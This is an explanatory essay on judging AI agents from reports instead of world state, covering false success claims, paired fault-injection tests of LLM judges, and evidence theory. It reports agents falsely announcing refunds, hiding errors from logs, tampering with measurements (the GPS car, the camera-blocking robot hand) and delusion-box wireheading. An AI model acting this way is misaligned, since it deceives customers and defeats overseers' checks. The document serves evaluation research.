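# Judging Reports About the World Versus Judging the World Itself

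## What an evaluator sees and what it is asked to judge

People who build or deploy AI systems need to know whether a system did what someone asked it to do. An evaluator is the person, program or model that makes this judgment. Often it is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give a verdict on the text or images it receives. Evaluators seldom observe the outcome directly, so they judge it from a summary, a log, a screenshot or another system's account. How much to trust the verdict depends on how that evidence was produced as well as on who evaluates it.

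Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline's customer-service agent, a language model that acts by calling software tools, telling a customer that it has updated their reservation and sent a $686 refund to their card. The airline's database has no record of either action. Advani calls this false success, which occurs when a system claims to have completed a task but the state of the world shows that it did not. False success made up a little under half of all failures in Advani's simulated airline and retail cases. Unlike a crash or a refusal, it triggers no alert, and the customer believes the matter is settled.

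### From world state to verdict

The world state, written s, is what is true once the agent has finished. In the airline example, s contains no refund. An observation, o, is anything about s that reaches an evaluator, such as a database read, a line in a log of tool calls, or the closing message to the customer. The closing message is also a report, because something composed it, choosing what to include and how to phrase it. An evaluator's view is the exact set of observations it receives about one case. The customer's view is only the closing message, while a monitor inside the airline might have the whole log. Each evaluator bases its verdict on its view, without direct access to s.

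The link between state and observation is a probability, P(o | s), the chance of seeing o when the world is in state s. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use this notation for human raters who see only part of what an AI system does. It makes the weakness of the refund message easy to calculate. Let s₁ be the state in which the refund exists and s₀ the state in which it does not. By Bayes' rule,

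P(s₁ | o) / P(s₀ | o) = [P(s₁) / P(s₀)] × [P(o | s₁) / P(o | s₀)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent writes its confident message in 95% of cases where the refund went through and in 90% of cases where it did not. An evaluator that starts at even odds should, after reading the message, put the probability that the refund went through at about 51%. If a database read shows a refund 99% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there is none, an evaluator starting from the same odds should reach 99% on seeing a refund there. Whatever its tone, the message is evidence of a refund only to the extent that it would appear less often if the refund had failed.

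The probability of an observation given the state, P(o | s), depends mostly on the instrument for a thermometer or a database, but for a report it also depends on the reporter, which is often the system being evaluated. Lang and colleagues assume in their mathematics that observations depend only on the state, though they name the reporter's influence as a further problem. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it is not.

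### Two questions in one verdict

"Did the agent handle this case well?" combines a question of fact (what happened?) with a question of value (how good is that?). Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where the two need separate answers. Its written procedure requires the agent to confirm that a customer is eligible before any money moves, but the refund tool, like a real payments interface, pays out whether or not the agent has checked. An agent that skips the check can therefore refund the right amount and send the same reply as a careful agent. The customer gets the money owed, but the agent hasn't handled the case as it should have. If an evaluator answers "yes" to the combined question, its user can't tell whether that means the customer was paid correctly or the agent followed the procedure.

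Asking the questions separately helps with that ambiguity. It does not stop a mistake about the facts from passing into the judgement of value. In the model that Lang and colleagues use, the rater holds a belief B(s | o), a probability for each possible state given the observations, and scores a case by its expected value under that belief:

score = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over the states s,

where G(s) is the value of the state. (Their version runs over whole sequences of states, and they go on to prove what can follow when a system trains on such scores.) Say that a refund duly paid is worth +1 and a customer wrongly told of a refund is worth −1. An evaluator who reads the airline message and is 95% sure that the refund exists arrives at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The true value is −1. There is nothing wrong with this evaluator's values: it rates the deception as badly as its designer wanted.

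The designer can't fix this with a harsher scale. With a penalty of 10 for a false claim, the score is still 0.45. The score turns negative only when the penalty exceeds 19, and then it does so for every case with that message, including those where the customer was telling friends about the prompt refund. Stricter values shift the verdict on both kinds of case together, because the evaluator can't tell them apart without a better belief about s.

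### Poor reasoning and missing evidence

An evaluator can form a false belief about s by reasoning badly from adequate evidence. Advani gave LLM judges the full record of each conversation, including tool calls and results, and in one condition added the benchmark's own specification of the task. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a random bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a random good one, where 0.5 is chance. Advani concludes that the judges had the information but relied on confident closing language instead of using it. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and better models can be expected to make fewer errors of this kind.

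In the case of Mohammadi's skipped check, by contrast, the reply to the customer is identical whether or not the check was done. An evaluator that reads only the request and the reply receives the same input either way, so its verdicts can differ only by chance, however capable the model is.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state the condition formally. Let w be the world of a task, h(w) what the evaluator sees of it, y the output under judgement, and a(y, w) whether y is acceptable in w. The view is good enough if, whenever two worlds w and w′ look the same to the evaluator, so that h(w) = h(w′), every possible output is either acceptable in both or unacceptable in both, so that a(y, w) = a(y, w′). This is less demanding than showing the evaluator everything, since a view can omit a great deal and still meet the condition. But if two worlds that deserve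 different verdicts look the same, the evaluator cannot tell them apart by reasoning more about what it sees.

They also measured how much the missing material matters. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Each judge saw the claims once without the document and once with it. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims left unflagged. Chance performance is 0.5.

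| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy across the three judges |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.565 to 0.587 |
| The claim and its source document | 0.775 to 0.795 |

The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it improved results by at most 0.022. The worst judge with the document easily beat the best judge without it. However, "world" in this experiment means a source text, not the state of a database, and Kumar and colleagues describe the flat line as a plateau over a narrow range of judges, not a proven ceiling. A model's background knowledge is a second, unreliable source of facts, and a more knowledgeable model could get more out of it. Supplying the source also doesn't always help much. On long-document summaries, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not make use of so long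 a text, which is another failure of reasoning rather than a lack of evidence.

It is worth finding out which kind of error a judge makes before paying for a better one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for question-answering systems by sorting their errors according to whether the supplied text held enough to answer the question. The strongest models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, are now old. They did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They were also right 35 to 62% of the time on insufficient text, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that the evidence supported it.

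Their definition counts a text as sufficient if it contains a plausible answer, even a false one. This matters more for reports than for encyclopaedia questions. The airline agent's message, for example, is entirely sufficient by that standard because it gives a plausible answer to whether the refund went through, although that answer is wrong.

### Incomplete, selectively framed, tampered with

Evidence can be incomplete without anyone meaning to mislead. In one case that Kumar and colleagues describe, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't say enough to settle the question. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, since a careful system should decline to guess. The same judge flagged the reply when it was also given the passages,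 because one of them gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot. Someone who sets up a check without the passages makes this error undetectable, probably without noticing.

When an evaluator judges an agent, the missing information is usually the state of something outside the text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists workspace files, database records, the contents of a screen, the results of running code and live web pages. The airline case also belongs here if the evaluator sees only the closing message. That message is false, but the evaluator has no reading of the database to check it against.

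Selective framing requires a reporter who chooses what to include. Lang and colleagues imagine an assistant that installs graphics drivers by typing commands. An installation fails, but the assistant has redirected the error messages to a place where the operating system discards them. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or failed and hid the error, and an optimistic user will prefer this log to an honest one that shows an error. The missing error is an omission, a fact that bears on the verdict but is absent from the report, even though every statement in the report is true. In a variant of the example, the assistant clutters the output with verbose logs.

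Measurement tampering means changing what the measurements show without bringing about the outcome they are meant to indicate. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hypothetical self-driving car that earns reward for reaching its destination. It discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In the notation above, the car has altered P(o | s) itself. Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent tampers when it pushes that relation outside the range its designers intended. Under this definition, an agent can turn a camera, and so change its picture, without tampering. Holding a photograph in front of the lens can count as tampering even though the camera still works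 perfectly and shows whatever is in front of it.

The line between selective framing and tampering with an instrument is not sharp, because redirecting an error stream also changes what a log can show. A workable test is whether the surviving observations are true; if they are, the problem is selective framing. The remedies also differ. An evaluator can fix an incomplete view with more material of the right kind. Checking a slanted report requires material that the reporter did not select, and if an instrument has been tampered with, more readings from it do not help.

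### The delusion box and the robot hand

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an early formal model of a system that improves its readings instead of the world. They placed a programmable layer, called the delusion box, between an idealised agent and its environment. The box transforms each observation from the environment before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent chooses the box's program as part of its action, so it can decide to receive whatever observations it likes.

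Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would use the delusion box. A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward between 0 and 1 contained in its observations, would program the box to always show a reward of 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to such a box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth more than p, and leaving it alone is worth less than p·r + (1 − p). The agent therefore does better by using the box whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is one half. A goal-seeking agent would use the box to feed itself observations that satisfy its goal, and an agent built to predict its inputs would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box, because it gains only from observations it could not foresee and would learn little from a box it programmed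 itself. These arguments concern agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau mostly do not present them as rigorous theorems.

As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw inputs, which would then serve only to keep the model accurate. This approach depends entirely on the model's accuracy. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will run into much simpler failures first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

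In the delusion box, the agent falsifies its own observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason not to do this when it shares its observations with whatever computes its reward, because it needs informative observations to act. That reason no longer applies when the evaluator observes separately, as an outside judge normally does, and the agent can then corrupt the evaluator's observations while keeping its own accurate.

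The human raters in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. An algorithm inferred a reward function from their choices and trained the system to maximise it. In one task, the raters wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to position the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The raters knew what a grasp was, but on a flat screen they could not distinguish a hand around the object from a hand in front of it. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could estimate depth. This fixed that one confusion, but not any others that a flat video might allow.

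## Finding out what an evaluator can detect

OpenAI's researchers learned of the robot hand's trick only after training had rewarded it. Whoever sets up an evaluator can look for such confusions beforehand by listing the states that deserve different verdicts and working out which of them would look the same to the evaluator.

In the support desk that Mohammadi built, for example, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount and reply. The table compares some incorrect runs with a correct one, for each of three views an evaluator might have.

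| What the agent did wrong | Request and reply | Refund on record | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order twice and never read the policy | same | same | differs |
| Paid the right amount without confirming eligibility | same | same | differs |
| Paid the full price when a restocking fee applied | same | differs | differs |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | differs | same | differs |
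| Stopped before paying | differs | differs | differs |

(In the third row the reply stays the same because Mohammadi's software keeps the original text. A real agent would probably mention the amount it had paid.)

An evaluator can't detect a fault marked "same" in its column. Whether that matters depends on the question the evaluator has to answer. An accountant who only wants to know whether customers received the right sums doesn't need to detect a skipped check.

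An evaluator may also see enough to detect a failure but not enough to find where it began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this with generated runs in which a chain of software components updates one record. In each faulty run, one of nine components passes on a reference to the wrong record, the update changes that record, and a final check detects the mismatch. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read the logs. When the logs held only the fields that common monitoring standards provide for, the models recognised failed runs almost perfectly but named the step where the error began in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full logs, they named it in 34 to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

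### Identical views

The claim that no evaluator can separate states with identical views has a two-line proof. Let q(o) be the probability that an evaluator flags a case when it observes o. Its flag rate in state s is

P(flag | s) = Σ q(o) · P(o | s), summed over the observations o.

If P(o | s) = P(o | s′) for every o, the two sums match term by term, so P(flag | s) = P(flag | s′).

The proof assumes only that the verdict depends solely on o. The result doesn't apply to an evaluator that can itself query the environment, because its queries add observations.

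The same formula sets a limit when two views are similar but not identical. In the airline example, the confident message follows 95% of successful refunds and 90% of failed ones. An evaluator that uses only the message does best by flagging every case where it is missing. This flags 10% of the failed refunds and 5% of the successful ones, and no method of reading the message can widen that gap beyond 5 percentage points. With the database read from the same example, the gap could reach 98 points.

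Evaluators don't necessarily notice when their input is insufficient to answer the question. Zhu and Pu took pairs of runs in which the bad reference came from different components, and hid fields until the two inputs matched byte for byte. The correct response was that the evidence was insufficient, and the prompt told the models to say so when that was the case. When few fields remained, no model named a single component as the origin. When the input kept a lot of irrelevant detail, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first lowered the rates for the first three to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but did not change the other two. It also increased the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer from 24% to 34%.

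### Blackwell's ordering

Statisticians have a general theory of when one source of evidence is better than another. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, used "experiment" for anything whose output depends probabilistically on the state, which covers every kind of view discussed here. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce its output from the other's output alone, perhaps with some added randomness. A summary is a garbling of the log if its writer had only the log to work from.

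*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves Blackwell's theorem in modern notation. According to the theorem, source Q is a garbling of source P exactly when every decision maker, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake, does at least as well with P as with Q. One direction is easier to prove than the other. If Q is a garbling of P, anyone who has P can produce Q from it and act as they would have acted on Q, so having P can't leave them worse off.

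Processing an observation therefore never adds information about the state. If a model summarises a log, a second model scores the summary and a third comments on the score, none of them can recover a fact that the log did not contain. But the theorem concerns ideal users of evidence, and real judges are often not ideal. Processing may still help a reader that has trouble with the raw material, like the judge in Kumar and colleagues' experiment that gained almost nothing from a very long source document.

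The ordering is partial, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) notes in its definition. One source ranks above another only if every decision maker prefers it, so many pairs have no ranking. In the table above, an evaluator can detect an invented promise from the reply but not the refund record, and a wrong payment from the refund record but not the reply. Neither source is a garbling of the other, so the better choice depends on which fault the user cares about. Having both is at least as good as having either alone.

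Blackwell showed that when there are only two states, such as "faulty" and "sound", two views can be compared by their false alarms and misses (errors of the first and second kinds). One view ranks above another if, at every false alarm rate, it can achieve a miss rate at least as low. A practical test has to measure the same two error rates.

### The paired test

Working through the states on paper gives an upper limit on what an evaluator could detect. Measuring how close a particular judge comes to that limit requires an experiment. Mohammadi's procedure, which adapts a long-standing way of testing software tests, is as follows.

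1. Take a run that is known to be correct. Mohammadi's come from a script that follows the written procedure in every case.
2. Insert one fault at a known step and replay the run, so that the tool results are the ones the software really returns.
3. Keep the original run as the fault's clean twin.
4. Record whether the fault changes the judge's view.
5. Show the judge each run separately, and subtract its flag rate on the clean twins from its flag rate on the faulty runs.

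The result is the paired difference, (b₁₀ − b₀₁)/n, where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the clean twin. A judge that flags every run scores 0, as does one that flags at random, on average.

Mohammadi applied this to 400 support-desk runs, 100 of them clean and 50 with each of six faults. Five of the faults are in the table above. The sixth, a request for the policy of a nonexistent product, also leaves the reply unchanged. Of the 300 faulty runs, 251 had a clean twin among the 100 clean runs and could be included in the paired difference.

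There were five judges. The first was a program with eight fixed rules. The second and third used Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters (14B), a model small enough to run on a workstation. One of these read only the request and the reply, while the other read the whole run and was instructed to check every step. The fourth took the majority verdict from three samples of the step-checking judge, and the fifth used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B for the same step-checking task. Recall in the table is the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged.

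| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 0.667 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| 14B, request and reply only | 0.613 | 0.33 | +0.16 |
| 14B, checks every step | 0.857 | 0.00 | +0.83 |
| 14B, majority of three samples | 0.843 | 0.01 | +0.81 |
| 8B, checks every step | 0.990 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the clean ones. It had the highest recall of the five judges, but its verdicts were useless for telling clean runs from the rest.

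The reply-only judge could not detect the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. In all 151 pairs with these faults, it gave the faulty run and its clean twin the same verdict, confidence and explanation, so its paired difference on each fault was zero. Its recall on these faults was still between 34 and 76%, which on its own would suggest partial detection.

The recall came from the judge's tendency to flag certain kinds of case, with or without a fault. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a correct refund, 10 of the 16 where the customer had already received the refund, and none of the other 50. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund, or refund too much, only when it pays a refund, so these faults occurred in cases the judge often flagged anyway. Subtracting its overall false alarm rate of 0.33 would not have corrected for this, because the skipped check,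 with recall of 0.74, would still appear to have a detection rate of 0.41. Each faulty run has to be compared with the same case without the fault.

Sorting the faults by seriousness does not remove the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that did not, so it seems to pick out the faults that matter. But the paired differences were +0.39 and +0.05 respectively, and they came entirely from the two faults that alter the reply.

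In October 2026 Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of its serving software. The reply-only judge's recall on the four invisible faults dropped to between 20 and 26%, although its input had not changed. The paired difference was zero both times.

### What the judge reads and what its instructions ask

The reply-only judge and the step-checking judge differed in both their instructions and what they saw, so Mohammadi tested each combination of the two. When the model saw only the reply, its paired difference on invisible faults was about zero even if it was told to check each step. The difference was +0.69 when the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, and +1.00 when it saw the steps and was told to check them. Seeing the steps was therefore necessary under either instruction, while the instruction mattered for the less conspicuous faults. When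 the model saw the steps but was told to judge only the reply, it caught every skipped check and every wrong payment, but only 6 of 50 cases where the agent looked up the order again and never read the policy.

The step-checking judge did not check everything it could see. The invented promise was the one fault it rarely caught, with a paired difference of +0.18. One faulty reply told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the run contains no such cancellation. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a €10 voucher, 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

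Taking a majority vote did not help, because the samples tended to miss the same invented promises. Of the 42 that the vote missed, all three samples had missed 32. The fixed rules missed all 50 invented promises because none of the eight rules checks the reply.

### The same test on medical records

A single simulated support desk is a narrow basis for conclusions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the same design on agents that read patients' records and submit orders for drugs, tests and referrals. The study has 416 faulty runs with eight types of error, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a laboratory check that the agent never made. The six judges were open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as adding a trailing zero to a number, to check that the judges weren't just reacting to any change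 in a run.

On errors that leave the final answer unchanged, judges that saw only the answer had a paired difference of −0.01 and flagged more than half of the correct runs. The paired difference rose to 0.46 when they also saw the agent's tool calls, and to 0.81 when they saw the record system's responses as well. The false alarm rate fell to 7%.

The answer-only judges did no better on errors that do change the answer, where the paired difference was 0.01 or less. In these cases the faulty answer differs from its twin, so the identical-view argument does not apply. But a judge that reads a wrong laboratory value and has no record to check it against sees only a plausible number. A "differs" in the table at the start of this section is therefore necessary for detection but not sufficient, because the evaluator also needs something in its view that shows the faulty version is wrong.

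Misreported values remained the hardest errors to detect. When judges saw the full record and the agent's reasoning, their paired difference on these errors was only 0.45, 0.18 lower than when they saw the record without the reasoning. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal evaluator never does worse with more information, so the drop comes from how the judges used the reasoning. In 9 of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record and still passed the run.

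Adding more judges of the same kind helped little here too. Combining all six raised the paired difference from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85. A checker with fixed rules caught 71% of the errors and a majority of the judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%, because they tended to miss different errors. The benchmark's own grader, which applies rules to the orders an agent submits, passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

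### How many flags are right

A test set contains far more faults than ordinary traffic does, and this changes what a flag is worth. Let θ be the share of cases that are faulty, r the judge's recall and f its false alarm rate. The share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

θr / (θr + (1 − θ)f).

Suppose 5% of cases are faulty. Out of 1,000 cases, Mohammadi's reply-only judge flags 0.613 × 50, or about 31, of the faulty ones and 0.33 × 950, or about 314, of the sound ones. About 9% of its flags are correct, compared with 5% if it flagged cases at random. If the paired difference of 0.163 also held in deployment, only about 8 of the 31 correct flags would be due to the fault, and the judge would have raised the rest even if the fault were absent.

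The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate, only about 55% of its flags would be right. Lowering the upper limit to 0.5%, where 90% of flags would be right, would take about 740 clean runs with no false alarms. It is therefore worth collecting many clean test cases. For the strongest of her six judges, Ghafouri calculates that 63% of flags would be right if 5% of cases were faulty, and 25% if 1% were.

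Sometimes the user wants to know how common faults are overall and has no need to identify each one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a classical correction for this. If the judge flags a share p of all cases, then p = θr + (1 − θ)f, and solving for the share of faulty cases gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Youden's J, is small. For the reply-only judge, J is 0.283. If that judge flags 34.4% of cases, the formula gives a fault rate of about 5%. If its true false alarm rate were 0.32 instead of 0.33, the fault rate would be about 8%. Testing the judge on 100 clean runs only places its false alarm rate somewhere between 0.24 and 0.43. For a fault that never reaches the view, recall equals the false alarm rate on comparable cases,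 so the formula divides by zero.

An evaluator's error rates on one system's output may not hold for another's. Fiedler had two judges mark answers to biology questions from two models. The judges' Youden's J scores were 0.09 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3, and 0.38 and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5. An evaluator may therefore need to be tested again when a newer agent replaces the one it was tested on.

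### Inserted faults and real ones

Paired tests measure whether an evaluator detects the faults that someone thought to insert. Mohammadi's agent is a script, each faulty run contains only one fault, and the two models are small and no longer recent. The zero on invisible faults holds for any model that sees only the same information, but the +0.83 does not carry over to other judges or tasks. The result on invented promises is based on four sentences.

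Mohammadi also let the 14B model act as the agent in 60 cases. The rule checker flagged 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops in the same series of tests. The inserted early stops end with a holding message, "I am looking into this and will get back to you." In the 7 cases the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as though the matter were resolved. Real failures may therefore be harder to catch than inserted ones of the same type, and an evaluator's designer should add real failures to the test as they turn up.

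The judge is also only one part of the evaluator. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and has a built-in LLM judge. Over 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The evidence comes from one company's product and the samples are small, but Zhang and colleagues could trace the cause. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of the notes described real kinds of problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The scoring form had no category for either, so the judge recorded nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the gate did not use its scores. The gate registered a failure only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. A paired test of the judge's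 notes might have gone well, but finding the fault would have required comparing the gate's own output on faulty runs and their clean twins.

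## Weighing an agent's own claim of success

Most of the real early stops that Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed ended in a reply that sounded as though the matter were settled. An evaluator often has such a reply and little else, so it needs a way to decide how much the reply is worth. Like the airline agent's refund message, a claim of success, c, is evidence only to the extent that the agent would make it less often after a failure (s₀) than after a success (s₁). The claim multiplies the odds of success by the likelihood ratio

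L = P(c | s₁) / P(c | s₀).

Two hypothetical agents each complete 80% of their tasks, so the odds of success are 4 to 1, and both announce success after 95% of the tasks they complete. Agent A also announces success after 90% of its failures, as in the refund example, while agent B does so after only 5%. For agent A, L is about 1.06, so an announcement raises the probability of success from 80% to 81%. For agent B, L is 19 and the probability rises to 99%. Because the two announcements may be worded identically, an evaluator can't weigh either one without knowing how often that agent announces success when it fails.

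The same reasoning applies to details and repeated assurances. A confirmation number adds weight only if the agent would be less likely to produce one when no refund was made. If the evaluator asks "Are you sure?", a second yes supports the claim only to the extent that it is more likely after a true claim than after a false one. Suppose agent A repeats a true claim 99% of the time and a false one 95% of the time. A second yes then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.04. A retraction would be more informative, because it is five times as likely after a false claim as after a true one.

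An agent's claim of success is asserted evidence, a record of what the agent says it did, while a database read after the action is attested evidence.

### How often failed agents claim success

Advani measured how often agents claim success after failing, the denominator of L. Most of the data comes from 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The benchmark's grader compares the final database with the state the task required, so it does not rely on the agent's messages. It marked 1,730 runs as failures.

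Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claiming success, and phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to process" counted as admitting failure. Advani labelled a run a false success if the message claimed success without admitting failure, an honest failure if it admitted failure without claiming success, and ambiguous if it did both or neither. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

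| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

(The percentages are shares of the failures, rounded.)

The labels can count a true claim as a false success, because the grader fails a run if any part of the final state is wrong, and the phrase search does not check which action the agent claimed. For example, an agent that paid the right refund but booked the wrong seat would count as a false success if it closed with "your refund has been processed".

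Suppose that 95% of successful runs (an invented figure) end in an equally clear claim. L is then about 2 for the airline and retail tasks and about 32 for telecom. At the benchmark's success rates, a claim of success would be right about 88% of the time in the airline and retail tasks, where about 78% of runs succeed, and more than 99% of the time in telecom.

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. That may discourage false claims, but Advani does not present it as a causal finding. Only one domain works this way, it has just 15 false successes, and it may differ from the others in other ways that matter.

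The variation between models is also large, so a figure measured on one agent is a poor guide to another. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Qwen's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. With the same invented 95%, L would be about 7 for GPT-5.2 and 1.2 for Qwen.

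The remaining data come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in email, payment, music and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not need to interpret any wording. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they wrote a status. Advani left these designs out because the status carried no information about whether their finished runs had succeeded. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and the agent had written "success" in 75.8% of them.

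Advani's counts are enough to calculate L. Runs of those two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times. Subtracting the 1,425 false successes leaves 589 successful runs, and no successful run recorded "fail". L is therefore 1 / 0.758, or 1.32, and a status of "success" raises the probability of success only from 24% to 29%. A status of "fail" was right all 454 times, so an agent's admission of failure can be excellent evidence even when its claims of success are nearly worthless. The models behind these runs, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are several generations old, so the figures illustrate the method better than they describe current agents.

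### How LLM judges handled the claims

An LLM judge that reads the whole run has more evidence than the agent's claim alone. Advani tested five judges on about 95 false successes and 105 true ones from tau2-bench. The table gives each judge's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | All agent messages removed | Whole run and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
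| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not run |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not run |

Two other prompts, one with a checklist and one that told the judge to go through the run turn by turn, gave at most 0.59.

The task specification listed the actions the agent should have taken. When Sonnet read the whole run, adding the specification raised its score from 0.576 to 0.632, and GPT-4o improved by a similar amount. Advani concludes that the specification made no difference, but he compares the 0.632 with a score of 0.640 from a test that left out both the specification and the closing message. Nobody tested the specification with the closing message removed. With about 100 runs of each kind, a score near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly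 0.04, so many of these differences could be noise. It is much clearer that every judge did badly under every prompt.

Four of the five judges did slightly better without the closing message, although Llama's gain was negligible. This offers some support for Advani's view that judges rely on confident closing language. Advani also tested this more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases, so confident wording alone can mislead a judge, though in most cases it did not.

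AppWorld runs have no closing message, and Advani argues that judges instead take a long series of actions as proof of success. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54. However, the test set contained only false successes and honest failures, so every run in it had failed. A perfect judge would have called all of them failures with equal confidence and scored 0.5. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether judges can tell a failed AppWorld run from a successful one.

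### Simple text classifiers

Advani also trained small classifiers that count words and pairs of words. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks absent from their training data. Each run takes about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a call to an LLM judge, so it is practical to screen every conversation.

These classifiers have no access to the database and learn how runs with false claims tend to read. Part of what they learn comes from the labelling, because Advani picked the false successes by their confident phrases but did not pick the true ones that way. Hiding the 30 most useful terms barely changed the score, so the classifiers do not depend on a few phrases. But classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest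 version's score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83.

The test with rewritten messages exposes the same weakness. After the rewrite, all 50 runs combined a failed task with a confident claim of success, so all were false successes by definition. The rewrite moved the classifier towards that verdict in only 10 of them.

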